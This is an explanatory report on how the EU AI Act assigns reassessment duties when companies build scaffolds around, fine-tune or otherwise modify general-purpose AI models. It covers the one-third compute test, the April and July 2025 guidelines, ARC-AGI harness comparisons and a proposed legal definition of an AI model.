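# Regulatory reassessment when downstream developers modify or build on AI models

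## Who must assess what under the EU AI Act

Regulatory reassessment is a new assessment of a product's risks or legal compliance that the law requires after the product has changed. AI models need it because they keep gaining capabilities after release, as other companies train them further on new data or, without changing the models themselves, add software that lets them take actions. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and contains several separate rules on who must carry out a reassessment after such changes.

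Suppose a software company licenses a large language model from its developer. The company reaches the model over the internet and cannot alter its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns input into output. It connects the model to a web browser, an interpreter that runs the code the model writes, and a memory that keeps notes between sessions. This surrounding software is called a scaffold. On its own, the model could draft an email or explain a piece of code, but the finished product can log in to a website, download a file, analyse it with a program it has just written and resume the job next week. The model's developer never tested any of these abilities, which raises the question of who, if anyone, must carry out a new assessment.

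A company that builds a general office assistant on another developer's AI model probably doesn't have to assess it under the Act. The model's developer may have to renew its own assessment of the model, but only if the model belongs to the most advanced class, which the Act treats as carrying systemic risk. If the company sells the same software for ranking job applicants, it must complete a full conformity assessment, though this requirement doesn't apply before December 2027. These duties differ because the Act has separate rules for models and products, and assigns duties by role.

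### Two tracks

Article 2 of the Act, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists AI systems and general-purpose AI models as separate objects of regulation. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission, in its published answers on such models, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model may still meet these criteria without qualifying, or qualify without meeting them. An AI system is the working product that combines a model with other components. Under Recital 97 of the Act, models are "essential components of AI systems" but need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

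So the company in the example has built a system that contains a model. The European Commission takes the same view of AI agents in its AI Act Service Desk answers. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and, because it usually has some interface, is also a system. Both sets of rules therefore apply, although the Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary.

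For general-purpose models, the provider's duties depend on the model's capabilities. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source releases. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

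For AI systems, duties depend mainly on purpose. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education and law enforcement, or if it has a safety role in a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device. Outside the high-risk class, the Act prohibits some practices and sets transparency rules for some systems, but most systems face no requirements. When the Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85% of systems would face none. The Annex III test does not measure capability, so an assistant that browses the web and runs its own code can carry lighter duties than a simple program that sorts CVs. A company is unlikely to escape the test by splitting a product into parts, because linked systems that jointly serve a high-risk purpose count as one, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's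 draft guidelines on classification.

### Provider, downstream modifier, deployer

The provider is the party that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The test is much the same for models and systems, so one product can have two providers. The developer is the provider of the model, and the company selling a system built on that model is the provider of the system. A developer can place a model on the market without releasing its weights, because the European Commission counts access over an interface, a cloud service or integration into an application, as well as a download. A provider outside the EU is covered if its model reaches the EU market.

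A downstream modifier is a party that modifies a general-purpose model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. A typical modification is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only in exceptional circumstances, which the Commission ties to a modification that uses more than a third of the original training compute. The company in the example has used no training compute, but the threshold does not settle whether connecting tools and a memory to a model can count as modifying it.

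The deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as an accounting firm whose staff work with the finished assistant. Deployers have lighter duties than providers and do not have to repeat the provider's assessment. Some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, but this assessment covers their own use of the system.

Under Article 25, a deployer or another third party can become the provider of a high-risk system, for example by substantially modifying the system or changing its purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, restates that the initial provider then stops being the provider of that specific system and the new provider takes over the obligations. The initial provider must still help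 with information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

### Four kinds of reassessment

The word "reassessment" covers four different jobs in this field, and a company can owe one of them without owing the others.

For a product maker, the most demanding obligation is a new conformity assessment, which belongs to the system track and applies only to high-risk systems. Before release, the provider must check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. The provider usually does this itself. Among the purposes in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessment bodies, while a system inside a regulated product follows the procedure in that product's own law. After release, a substantial modification, roughly an unplanned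 change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose, can require a new assessment. Ordinary evolution does not require one, but the European Commission expects providers to anticipate it in their risk management.

The rules on substantial modification presuppose a first conformity assessment, because they compare the changed product with an assessed baseline. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a case close to the one above, in which the provider of a general-purpose chat system adds external tools, planning and reasoning so that the system acts far more autonomously. Such a system never went through a conformity assessment, so it has no baseline. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, but this point follows from the structure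 of the Act, regardless of any sympathy for the industry.

In a renewed systemic-risk assessment, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it fail or misbehave), and must assess and mitigate risks at the level of the whole Union. The assessment is not about whether one customer's product meets a product standard. According to the European Commission, these risks may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Scaffolds such as a browser or a code interpreter are ways of using a model, so the provider may have to consider capabilities that appear only in products other companies have built. The company that built the scaffold does not share this duty unless it becomes a model provider itself.

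The duty to update documentation is much less demanding. Providers of general-purpose models keep one file for the authorities, on matters such as architecture, training and energy consumption, and another for companies that build on the model, on its intended tasks, its technical requirements and the tools needed to integrate it. They must keep both current throughout the model's life. Providers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from keeping either file if they meet certain conditions. Recording a change in these files does not by itself oblige anyone to test the result. If a customer connects the model to a browser, the architecture and training data stay the same, so it is hard to see what the developer would have to rewrite, unless the developer itself began to offer the model for use with a browser. High-risk systems have separate technical documentation, which their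 providers maintain.

Monitoring is continuous and does not depend on a modification to trigger it. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse information about its performance after release, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk must track and report serious incidents. Neither activity is strictly a reassessment, but the results of either can lead to one. For example, if a recruitment tool has been given a memory and monitoring shows that it now ranks applicants less accurately the longer it runs, the provider has evidence that the system may no longer meet the requirements it once met.

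### When the duties apply

The July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the model rules, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out. The table combines the amended Articles 111 and 113 with the Commission's dates for models.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
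| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines; general application date of the Act |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems with a purpose in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for systems in regulated products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
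| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The two postponed dates cover only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The conformity assessment procedure is in Section 5 and post-market monitoring is in a later chapter, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. They have little practical effect yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, and the provider's duty to have it assessed is in Section 3, along with Article 25. The sensible reading is that the Act does not require a new conformity assessment for a scaffold change made today.

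Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to systems that reach the market before the relevant date only once their design changes significantly, apart from the 2030 deadline for public authorities. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 39 that the first unit of a given type and model fixes the date for all later units, as long as the design stays the same. After a significant change, the provider must comply in full, including with conformity assessment. For example, if a vendor launches a recruitment tool in mid-2027 and connects it to a browser and a memory in 2028, that update could end the exemption and require the tool's first conformity assessment under the Act. Under recital 177 of the original Act, "significant change" here is equivalent in substance to substantial modification. The Commission also uses "significant change" in its test for modified models,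 but with a different meaning.

### Who enforces the rules

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, acting through its AI Office. A member state's market surveillance authority normally enforces the rules for systems. Under the amendment, however, the AI Office has exclusive competence over a system if the same company, or companies in the same corporate group, developed both the system and the model it uses. This does not apply in certain fields, such as regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The AI Office is also responsible for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

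In the opening case, the company bought its model from someone else, so a national authority supervises the product while the Commission supervises the model. If the model's developer had built the same scaffold itself, the AI Office would normally supervise both. Splitting supervision may matter in practice because the risk arises from combining the model with the scaffold. A national authority that needs the model's documentation can ask the AI Office to request it.

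The Commission and national authorities have had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*, so there is little enforcement practice to draw on. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

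Until cases reach the courts, companies depend heavily on Commission guidelines, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission acknowledges this and adds that it will base its own enforcement on its guidelines for general-purpose models. A company that stays well below the one-third compute figure can therefore expect the Commission not to treat it as a model provider, though a court might read the Act differently. For AI systems, *Article 96*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, but in June 2026 Schnurr still described them as forthcoming.

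## What a scaffold adds, and whether it belongs to the model or the system

The company in the opening example changed only the software around its model. Because the Act has separate rules for models and systems, the company's duties depend partly on whether adding a browser, a code interpreter and a memory changes the model or only the product that contains it. The distinction matters more because recent tests suggest that scaffolds can improve performance a great deal, at least on the tasks they measure.

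### From a prompt to new weights

The table orders ten changes that a downstream developer can make by how far they reach into the model.

| Change | What the developer does | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Writes standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation | None |
| Retrieval | Adds software that looks up documents and puts passages into the model's input | None |
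| Tools | Lets the model request actions, such as a web search, that other software carries out | None |
| Memory | Stores notes and returns them to the model in later steps or sessions | None |
| Control loop | Calls the model repeatedly, feeding back the result of each step | None |
| Several agents | Gives separate roles to copies of one model, or to different models | None |
| More computation per answer | Lets the model reason for longer, or generates many answers and selects one | None |
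| Learned prompt | Uses training to find an input that improves performance, sometimes as numbers instead of words | None, though the input may now contain trained numbers |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights that work alongside the original ones | New weights join the originals |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains the original weights further | The originals change |

The adapter is the first row in the table that changes the weights. It alters how the model turns a given input into output, even though the original weights keep their values. The rows above it alter what the model receives, how often it runs or what happens to its output. The order of the first seven rows is loose, and most products combine several of them. The company in the example uses tools and a memory, and an assistant that works through a job in many steps also needs a control loop.

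A product can learn from experience with or without changes to its model's weights. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reviews methods of both kinds. Reflexion (2023) stores feedback on earlier attempts in a memory that the model reads before it tries again, and leaves the weights unchanged. Akyürek and colleagues (2025) instead updated a model's weights while it worked on each puzzle, with surprisingly strong gains. A customer might see an assistant that improves with practice in both cases, but only the second method involves training, which is what the Commission's one-third test counts.

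### Gains with the weights held fixed

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, gives the clearest recent measurement of what a scaffold adds. ARC-AGI-3, one of ARC Prize's benchmarks (standard tests) for AI, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the same non-public games in two harnesses, which are scaffolds that connect a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

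| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

Astra's best scores, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap between the harnesses is at least 35.9 points at every level. The harness made more difference than the effort setting. With effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best Standard score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every level. At maximum effort, the whole test cost $17,332, against $26,098 in the Standard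 harness. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

The Next Web also corrects a comparison that it and many other outlets had repeated, between Astra's 99.9% and the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so part of the apparent gain came from the scaffold rather than the new model.

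The size of such a gain depends on the baseline, and ARC Prize deliberately keeps its Standard harness minimal. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol still had access to recent moves and short notes about them, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the same measure.

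OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an interest in the outcome. It also used public games, whereas ARC Prize reports record scores only on non-public tasks, to limit overfitting and contamination, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). But both of OpenAI's runs used the same games, so earlier exposure to them can't easily explain the difference. ARC Prize's own later test of Astra supported the same conclusion.

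OpenAI says that its models learn in training to keep their reasoning, and that the official harness therefore suppressed an ability they already had. On that view, OpenAI's own harness added little and mostly left that ability intact. Either way, a regulator faces much the same practical problem. Every test runs the model in some harness, so no score measures the weights alone, and a developer that has tested a model in one harness knows only a limited amount about what it can do in another. The change in harness can also be very small. With GPT-5.6, an API customer retains the reasoning just by passing along the identifier of the previous response.

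In these two comparisons, the model's own developer built the features, and it knows its model better than any customer does. Land, an independent researcher, built a scaffold around OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3. Land tested it on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The scaffold collects up to 29 independent solutions, some produced by reasoning in text, some by working from images and some by writing code. Three language models acting as judges then read all the solutions and the reasoning behind them. Each judge gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, and the two grids with the most points become the two guesses that the test allows.

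The system scored 72.9% on the non-public tasks, at $38.99 per task. The best single model at the time, GPT-5.2 Pro, scored 54.2%. ARC Prize verified the result, but the paper has not been peer reviewed. Extra computation probably explains part of the gain, since the program makes many attempts at each puzzle, but how it chose among them also mattered. On the public tasks, the judges got seven more answers right than a majority vote would have and accounted for only 13% of the total cost.

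Adding software doesn't always help. Land found that prescriptive prompt templates and repeated rounds of refinement made results worse because they reduced the variety of ideas. A scaffold that only selects among answers also can't solve a task that its models never solve. On one puzzle, all 29 candidate answers were wrong, so the judges had no correct answer to pick.

A scaffold that lets the model run code has no such limit. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which provides a sandbox, a closed environment for running programs. Astra wrote its own tools for each game. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and another that modelled the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter. If a product includes an interpreter,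 its list of tools at release may understate what it can do, because the model can write more.

The largest gain claimed for an outside scaffold rests on much weaker evidence. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score with Claude Opus 5, against 30.16% for the same model on ARC Prize's leaderboard. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for agents, reported the higher score itself, and the two scores may not come from the same games or conditions. The result would need independent confirmation before anyone could treat it as a measure of what a downstream developer can add.

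None of these tests measures danger. ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as tightly bounded, with deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, and accepts that it doesn't represent the complexity of the real world. A scaffold's success at puzzle games doesn't show whether it would help someone break into a network. A scaffold can also raise risk without raising any score. An assistant connected to a company's bank account is no better at puzzles than before, but its mistakes can now cost the company money.

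Even a system prompt, the first row of the table, can be enough to cause harm. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) describes the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app built on another company's language model. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted the app's two developers of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already generate sexual content and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court focused instead on what they had done around the model, including how they had changed the system prompt and configured safety constraints. This was a criminal case under Chinese law, and the developers have appealed, but it depended on the same distinction between a model and the system built on it that the AI Act requires.

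### What the Act calls a model

The Act defines a system much more fully than a model. Article 3(1), in the official text of *Article 3* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) explains what makes "an AI model" general-purpose but not what an AI model is.

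Under Article 3(66), a general-purpose AI system is an AI system that builds on a general-purpose model and can serve a variety of purposes, either used directly or integrated into other systems. The office assistant in the opening example fits this definition, and it would still be a system if its maker sold it to other software companies as a component.

Recital 97, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, comes closest to drawing a boundary between model and system, because it places a user interface outside the model. But recitals help courts interpret the Act without creating duties, and an interface is an easy example. A browser that the model calls while answering is less obviously separate from it. The recital also says that companies may modify or fine-tune models into new models. Using both verbs suggests that fine-tuning is only one way to modify a model, which is also the Commission's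 view, but leaves open whether a modification must change the weights.

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission says it understands "model" in a broad sense, because developers produce models through an iterative process that is hard to divide up. It applies this broad sense to a model's development over time, counting everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of one lifecycle, so that the provider can't treat each new version as a separate model. Its examples are distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), quantisation (storing the weights less precisely) and merging weights, all of which produce or alter weights. These examples give little support to the idea that another company's browser tool becomes part of the model.

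It is harder to say whether tool use belongs to the model or the system. If a provider argues that its model isn't among the most advanced despite crossing the compute threshold, the European Commission strongly advises the provider to submit information on the model's "expected tool use" and expected context length (how much text it can take in at once). In its answers on AI agents, the Commission also states that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating it as carrying systemic risk. It may seem odd for tools to help classify a model if they lie outside it.

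The two positions are compatible if one separates the ability to use a tool from the tool itself. Developers can train a model to decide when to call a tool and how to use what comes back, as Land notes in describing Toolformer, a 2023 method. That ability is in the weights, while the tool, such as a browser, is ordinary software that another company may have written. So a scaffold's being outside the model does not settle whether an assessment of the model has to consider it. An assessor who wants to know how the model behaves in use still has to consider the scaffolds it may run in.

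### A test based on trained parameters

Sun and colleagues set out to supply the missing definition. They searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Many of the official definitions come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose wording also shaped the Act's definition of an AI system. In 2024 the OECD described a model as a core component of a system, with parameters that change while developers build it and usually stay fixed after deployment. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, chiefly the weights.

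Sun and colleagues derive a two-part test from this description. An item belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the model's architecture, in the narrow sense of the exact specification of the calculations that apply the parameters to an input, because the parameters alone can't produce an output. A system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any other components.

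Most entries in the table are easy to classify with this test. A system prompt is text and a retrieval database holds documents, so neither belongs to the model. The temperature setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word, does not belong to it either. A low-rank adapter (LoRA), the best-known kind of adapter, does belong to the model because it consists of trained parameters that adjust the original ones. Agents with memory stores, planning modules and tools are systems. By this test, none of the company's three additions in the opening example changes the model.

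Filters are harder to classify. A filter that blocks a list of words has no trained parameters, but many filters are classifiers that a developer has trained on examples. Sun and colleagues allow that a trained filter may be part of the model, yet elsewhere they treat output filters as components of the system. Another of their rules treats several trained parts as a single model if they work together to produce one inference and can't do so separately. A safety classifier can judge text without the language model, so under this rule it makes more sense to call it a second model in the same system.

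One objection is that the test follows how engineers build products and ignores what the products can do. Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% would count as a change to the system alone, while an adapter that only gives a model a company's house style would count as a change to the model. Sun and colleagues accept that their definition is narrow. They argue that a legislator who wants to cover more should extend the rules openly instead of broadening the meaning of "model", and that regulators should revise the boundary if it stops matching real differences in control and responsibility. They also criticise proposals that start from the size of a change, such as Hacker and Holweg's division of modifications into substantial and insubstantial ones, for leaving unclear what has changed.

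The narrow definition fits the opening example well because it follows who controls each component. The model's developer controls the weights, and the company controls the browser, the interpreter and the memory. An authority can also apply the definition without running tests, by checking whether a component contains trained numbers. The definition is still a proposal, and the paper suggests that the Commission adopt it in updated guidelines, which would not require amending the Act. Adopting it would still leave a gap, because the paper does not settle whether an agent's tools are part of the system or outside it. That could matter if, for instance, the assistant sends its searches to a service that a third company runs and can change without notice.

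### Cases near the boundary

Suppose the company replaces its own code interpreter with one that the model's developer hosts, and also switches on the developer's features for retaining reasoning and compacting conversations. The company's own scaffold is now only a few settings, and everything else arrives through the same connection as the model. In Sun and colleagues' view, the interpreter and the compaction software remain outside the model even when sold with it, and a developer that sells the whole bundle as a "model" still has a model provider's duties. Developers' labels are a poor guide to this distinction. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although that document also covers product-level safety filtering.

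The hosted bundle may itself be a general-purpose AI system, because Article 3(66) covers systems that other companies integrate into their own. If so, the company would be building its assistant on a system as well as a model, but it would still be the provider of the finished assistant. The European Commission confirms that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system on the market, the duties for models apply alongside those for systems. Hosting also changes who can assess the combination of model and tools. The developer chose the hosted tools and can test its model with them before release, which it can't do with an interpreter that a customer wrote.

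One remedy, which Sun and colleagues endorse, is for each provider to state in its documentation exactly where its model ends. Customers would then know which parts the provider regards as its own. But a provider could set that boundary where its duties would be lightest, so an authority would be unwise to treat the statement as conclusive.

Learned prompts come in two forms, which the test treats differently. In one, software tries many wordings and keeps the one that works best. The result is text, so it falls outside the model just as a handwritten system prompt does, however much computation went into finding it. In the other, often called a soft prompt, training produces a sequence of numbers that enters the model where the numbers representing words normally go. These numbers are trained parameters, they are stored as a component of the product, and they are useless without the model.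 Sun and colleagues don't include learned prompts in their list of components, but by the logic they apply to adapters, a soft prompt would be part of the model.

This result is uncomfortable because a soft prompt leaves all the original weights unchanged and could have the same effect as a well-chosen sentence. But a rule based only on whether the original weights have changed would be worse. It would also put adapters outside the model, so developers could avoid being treated as having modified a model by saving what they had trained in a separate file. The question will seldom arise for a company like the one in the example, since an ordinary text interface doesn't let it insert a soft prompt.

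A developer can keep an adapter in its own small file and attach it only when a request needs it. One base model might serve a law firm with one adapter and a hospital with another. Under Sun and colleagues' test, each adapter is part of a model when the product uses it, wherever the file is stored. But an adapter can't perform inference alone, so a company that publishes only the adapter has arguably released only part of a model. The test also doesn't determine whether attaching an adapter creates a new model or a modified version of the old one. If the model's developer hosts the adapter and trains it on a customer's data, it may be unclear whether the developer or the customer made the modification. The European Commission decides this case by case, and considers control over the weights a potentially important factor.

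Switching adapters also makes it harder to separate software from weights. A scaffold that selects the legal adapter for one question and the medical adapter for the next trains nothing, but it changes which trained parameters produce the answer. The adapters belong to the model, and the code that selects them belongs to the system if it follows fixed rules.

Routers raise a similar problem on a larger scale. A router is software that sends each request to one of several models, such as a cheaper one for simple questions and a stronger one for hard ones. It resembles a mixture-of-experts model, which internally directs each piece of input to some of its many groups of weights, called experts. Sun and colleagues count a mixture-of-experts model as one model, because its experts and routing mechanism produce each inference together and its developer did not design them to operate separately.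 By the same reasoning, the models behind a router are separate models, because each can answer a question alone, and the whole arrangement is a system even if a company sells it under a single name. If the router is a trained classifier, it is one more model in that system. Merging is different, because combining the weights of two models produces a single new set of weights.

A company can therefore place a more capable model behind its router without training anything. The models' weights don't change, but the product may gain abilities that nobody has tested in that setting. Land's program is similar, except that it runs its models on the same puzzle and compares their answers instead of choosing one model in advance. Neither OpenAI nor Google could have measured the extra 18.7 points by testing its own model alone.

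## When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The AI Act places the duties for general-purpose models on their providers, so a company that builds on another developer's model has those duties only if it becomes a provider itself. Under Recital 97, modifying or fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the company that modified it becomes the new model's provider. Under section 3.2 of the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the company becomes the provider if the change is significant, and a compute figure indicates when a modification normally meets that test. Under a separate rule in the guidelines, a company can become a provider without modifying a model if the model's developer has kept it out of the EU.

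### The test of significant change

The Commission starts from its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, which allows authorities to treat a product as new after important changes meant to alter its original performance, purpose or type. The Commission reasons that, similarly, not every change to a model needs to create a new provider. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

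A significant change in any one of these is enough, and one can change without the others. Further training on medical records might make a model much better in one field without widening the range of things it can do. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests could raise its systemic risk without making it more general or capable.

Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a modifier counts as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission doesn't define a "significant" modification or name a benchmark for identifying one. It expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model enough to matter to authorities and to companies that build on it, and to have used a lot of new data, which is relevant to copyright. The Commission adds that the provider of a model with systemic risk could not reasonably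 have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk.

### Calculating the threshold

For large language models of the usual design, the Commission accepts this approximation of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The formula assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. The table applies it to a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters.

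| Activity | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | 10 billion | 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Adding a scaffold | None | 0 |

The customer's fine-tuning uses 1/500 of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so that number cancels out when the two amounts of compute are compared. A company that fine-tunes all of a dense model's weights therefore exceeds the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

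Companies can also calculate the computation used from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed actually used. In one example, the Commission assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, reaching the threshold in the table would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or 1,000 chips running for seven weeks. The customer's fine-tuning would take the same 1,000 chips less than two and a half hours.

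Developers often keep their training compute secret. If a company modifying a model can't be expected to know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

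The one-third rule would give these figures for the smallest models that normally fall into each class, so they are strict for larger models. If the customer in the table knew nothing about the original training, its threshold would drop from 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, 63 times lower. Its fine-tuning would still use only about an eighth of the lower threshold. But a company planning a bigger project has good reason to look for the developer's parameter and token counts before it relies on the fallback.

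Near the threshold, the calculation may not show whether a modifier counts as a provider. The Commission accepts estimates of training compute with an error of up to 30%. A modifier might estimate that it has used 20% of the original compute, but if its estimates of its own compute and the original compute were each off by 30% in opposite directions, the true share could be 37%.

### What counts as training compute

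For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For models with systemic risk, it uses a cumulative figure that generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Developers must also use the cumulative figure to determine whether a model crosses the 10^25 threshold.

The cumulative figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. If the developer merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, it must add the compute used to train them. It may leave out compute used for tests that only diagnose the model, for failed experiments that its researchers learned from, and for training a larger model that it then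 distils into a smaller one.

Running a model inside a scaffold can also use a lot of compute, as Land's repeated attempts at each puzzle did. But this is inference, the running of an already trained model, and it updates no parameters. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the inference stage, compares existing compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. It lists the AI Act as not addressing the matter. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: unusually heavy use of inference, fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models and expanding a model.

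The European Commission's April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, explicitly excluded from cumulative training compute any activity that improves a model's capabilities at inference time, and gave scaffolding as the example. The final guidelines lack that sentence, but it is hard to read them as counting scaffolding. Their general rule about "all compute that contributed" to capabilities could seem to include it when read alone, but the rule is about how to measure the compute used to train a model, and the Commission gives no sign that it meant to reverse its position.

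Inference does count, however, when its outputs are used for training. Suppose a company runs its assistant on thousands of jobs, keeps the best tenth of the transcripts and fine-tunes the model on them. If the original model carries systemic risk and the transcripts are private, the compute used to generate all of them counts, including those the company discarded. Generating a token takes very roughly a third as much compute as training on one. Generating ten tokens for each one kept would therefore take about three times as much compute as the fine-tuning, making the total more than four times the compute for fine-tuning alone.

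### From the April draft to the final text

The Commission changed the test considerably between April and July 2025.

| Point | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | About 3 × 10^21 FLOP | A third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if unknown |
| Threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP | A third of the original compute, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if unknown |
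| Status of the threshold | A presumption that the modifier is the provider | An indicative criterion |
| Modification that lifts an ordinary model's total above 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk duties for the modifier, if it could be expected to know the original figure | No separate rule |
| Large changes by the original provider | Could create a distinct model | Always part of the same model |

Under the draft, the customer in the worked example would have become a provider, because its 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP exceeded the fixed threshold for ordinary models. Under the final version, the threshold is 500 times the compute the customer used. Both versions use the fraction one third, but the draft took a third of a fixed classification threshold, whatever the size of the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, is therefore wrong in substance when it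 describes the threshold for modifiers as unchanged.

The Commission switched to a relative threshold to treat models of different sizes equally. Training a large model on a given amount of data takes more compute than training a small one. Under a fixed threshold, a company that modified a larger model would therefore be more likely to count as its provider, even if it used the same data.

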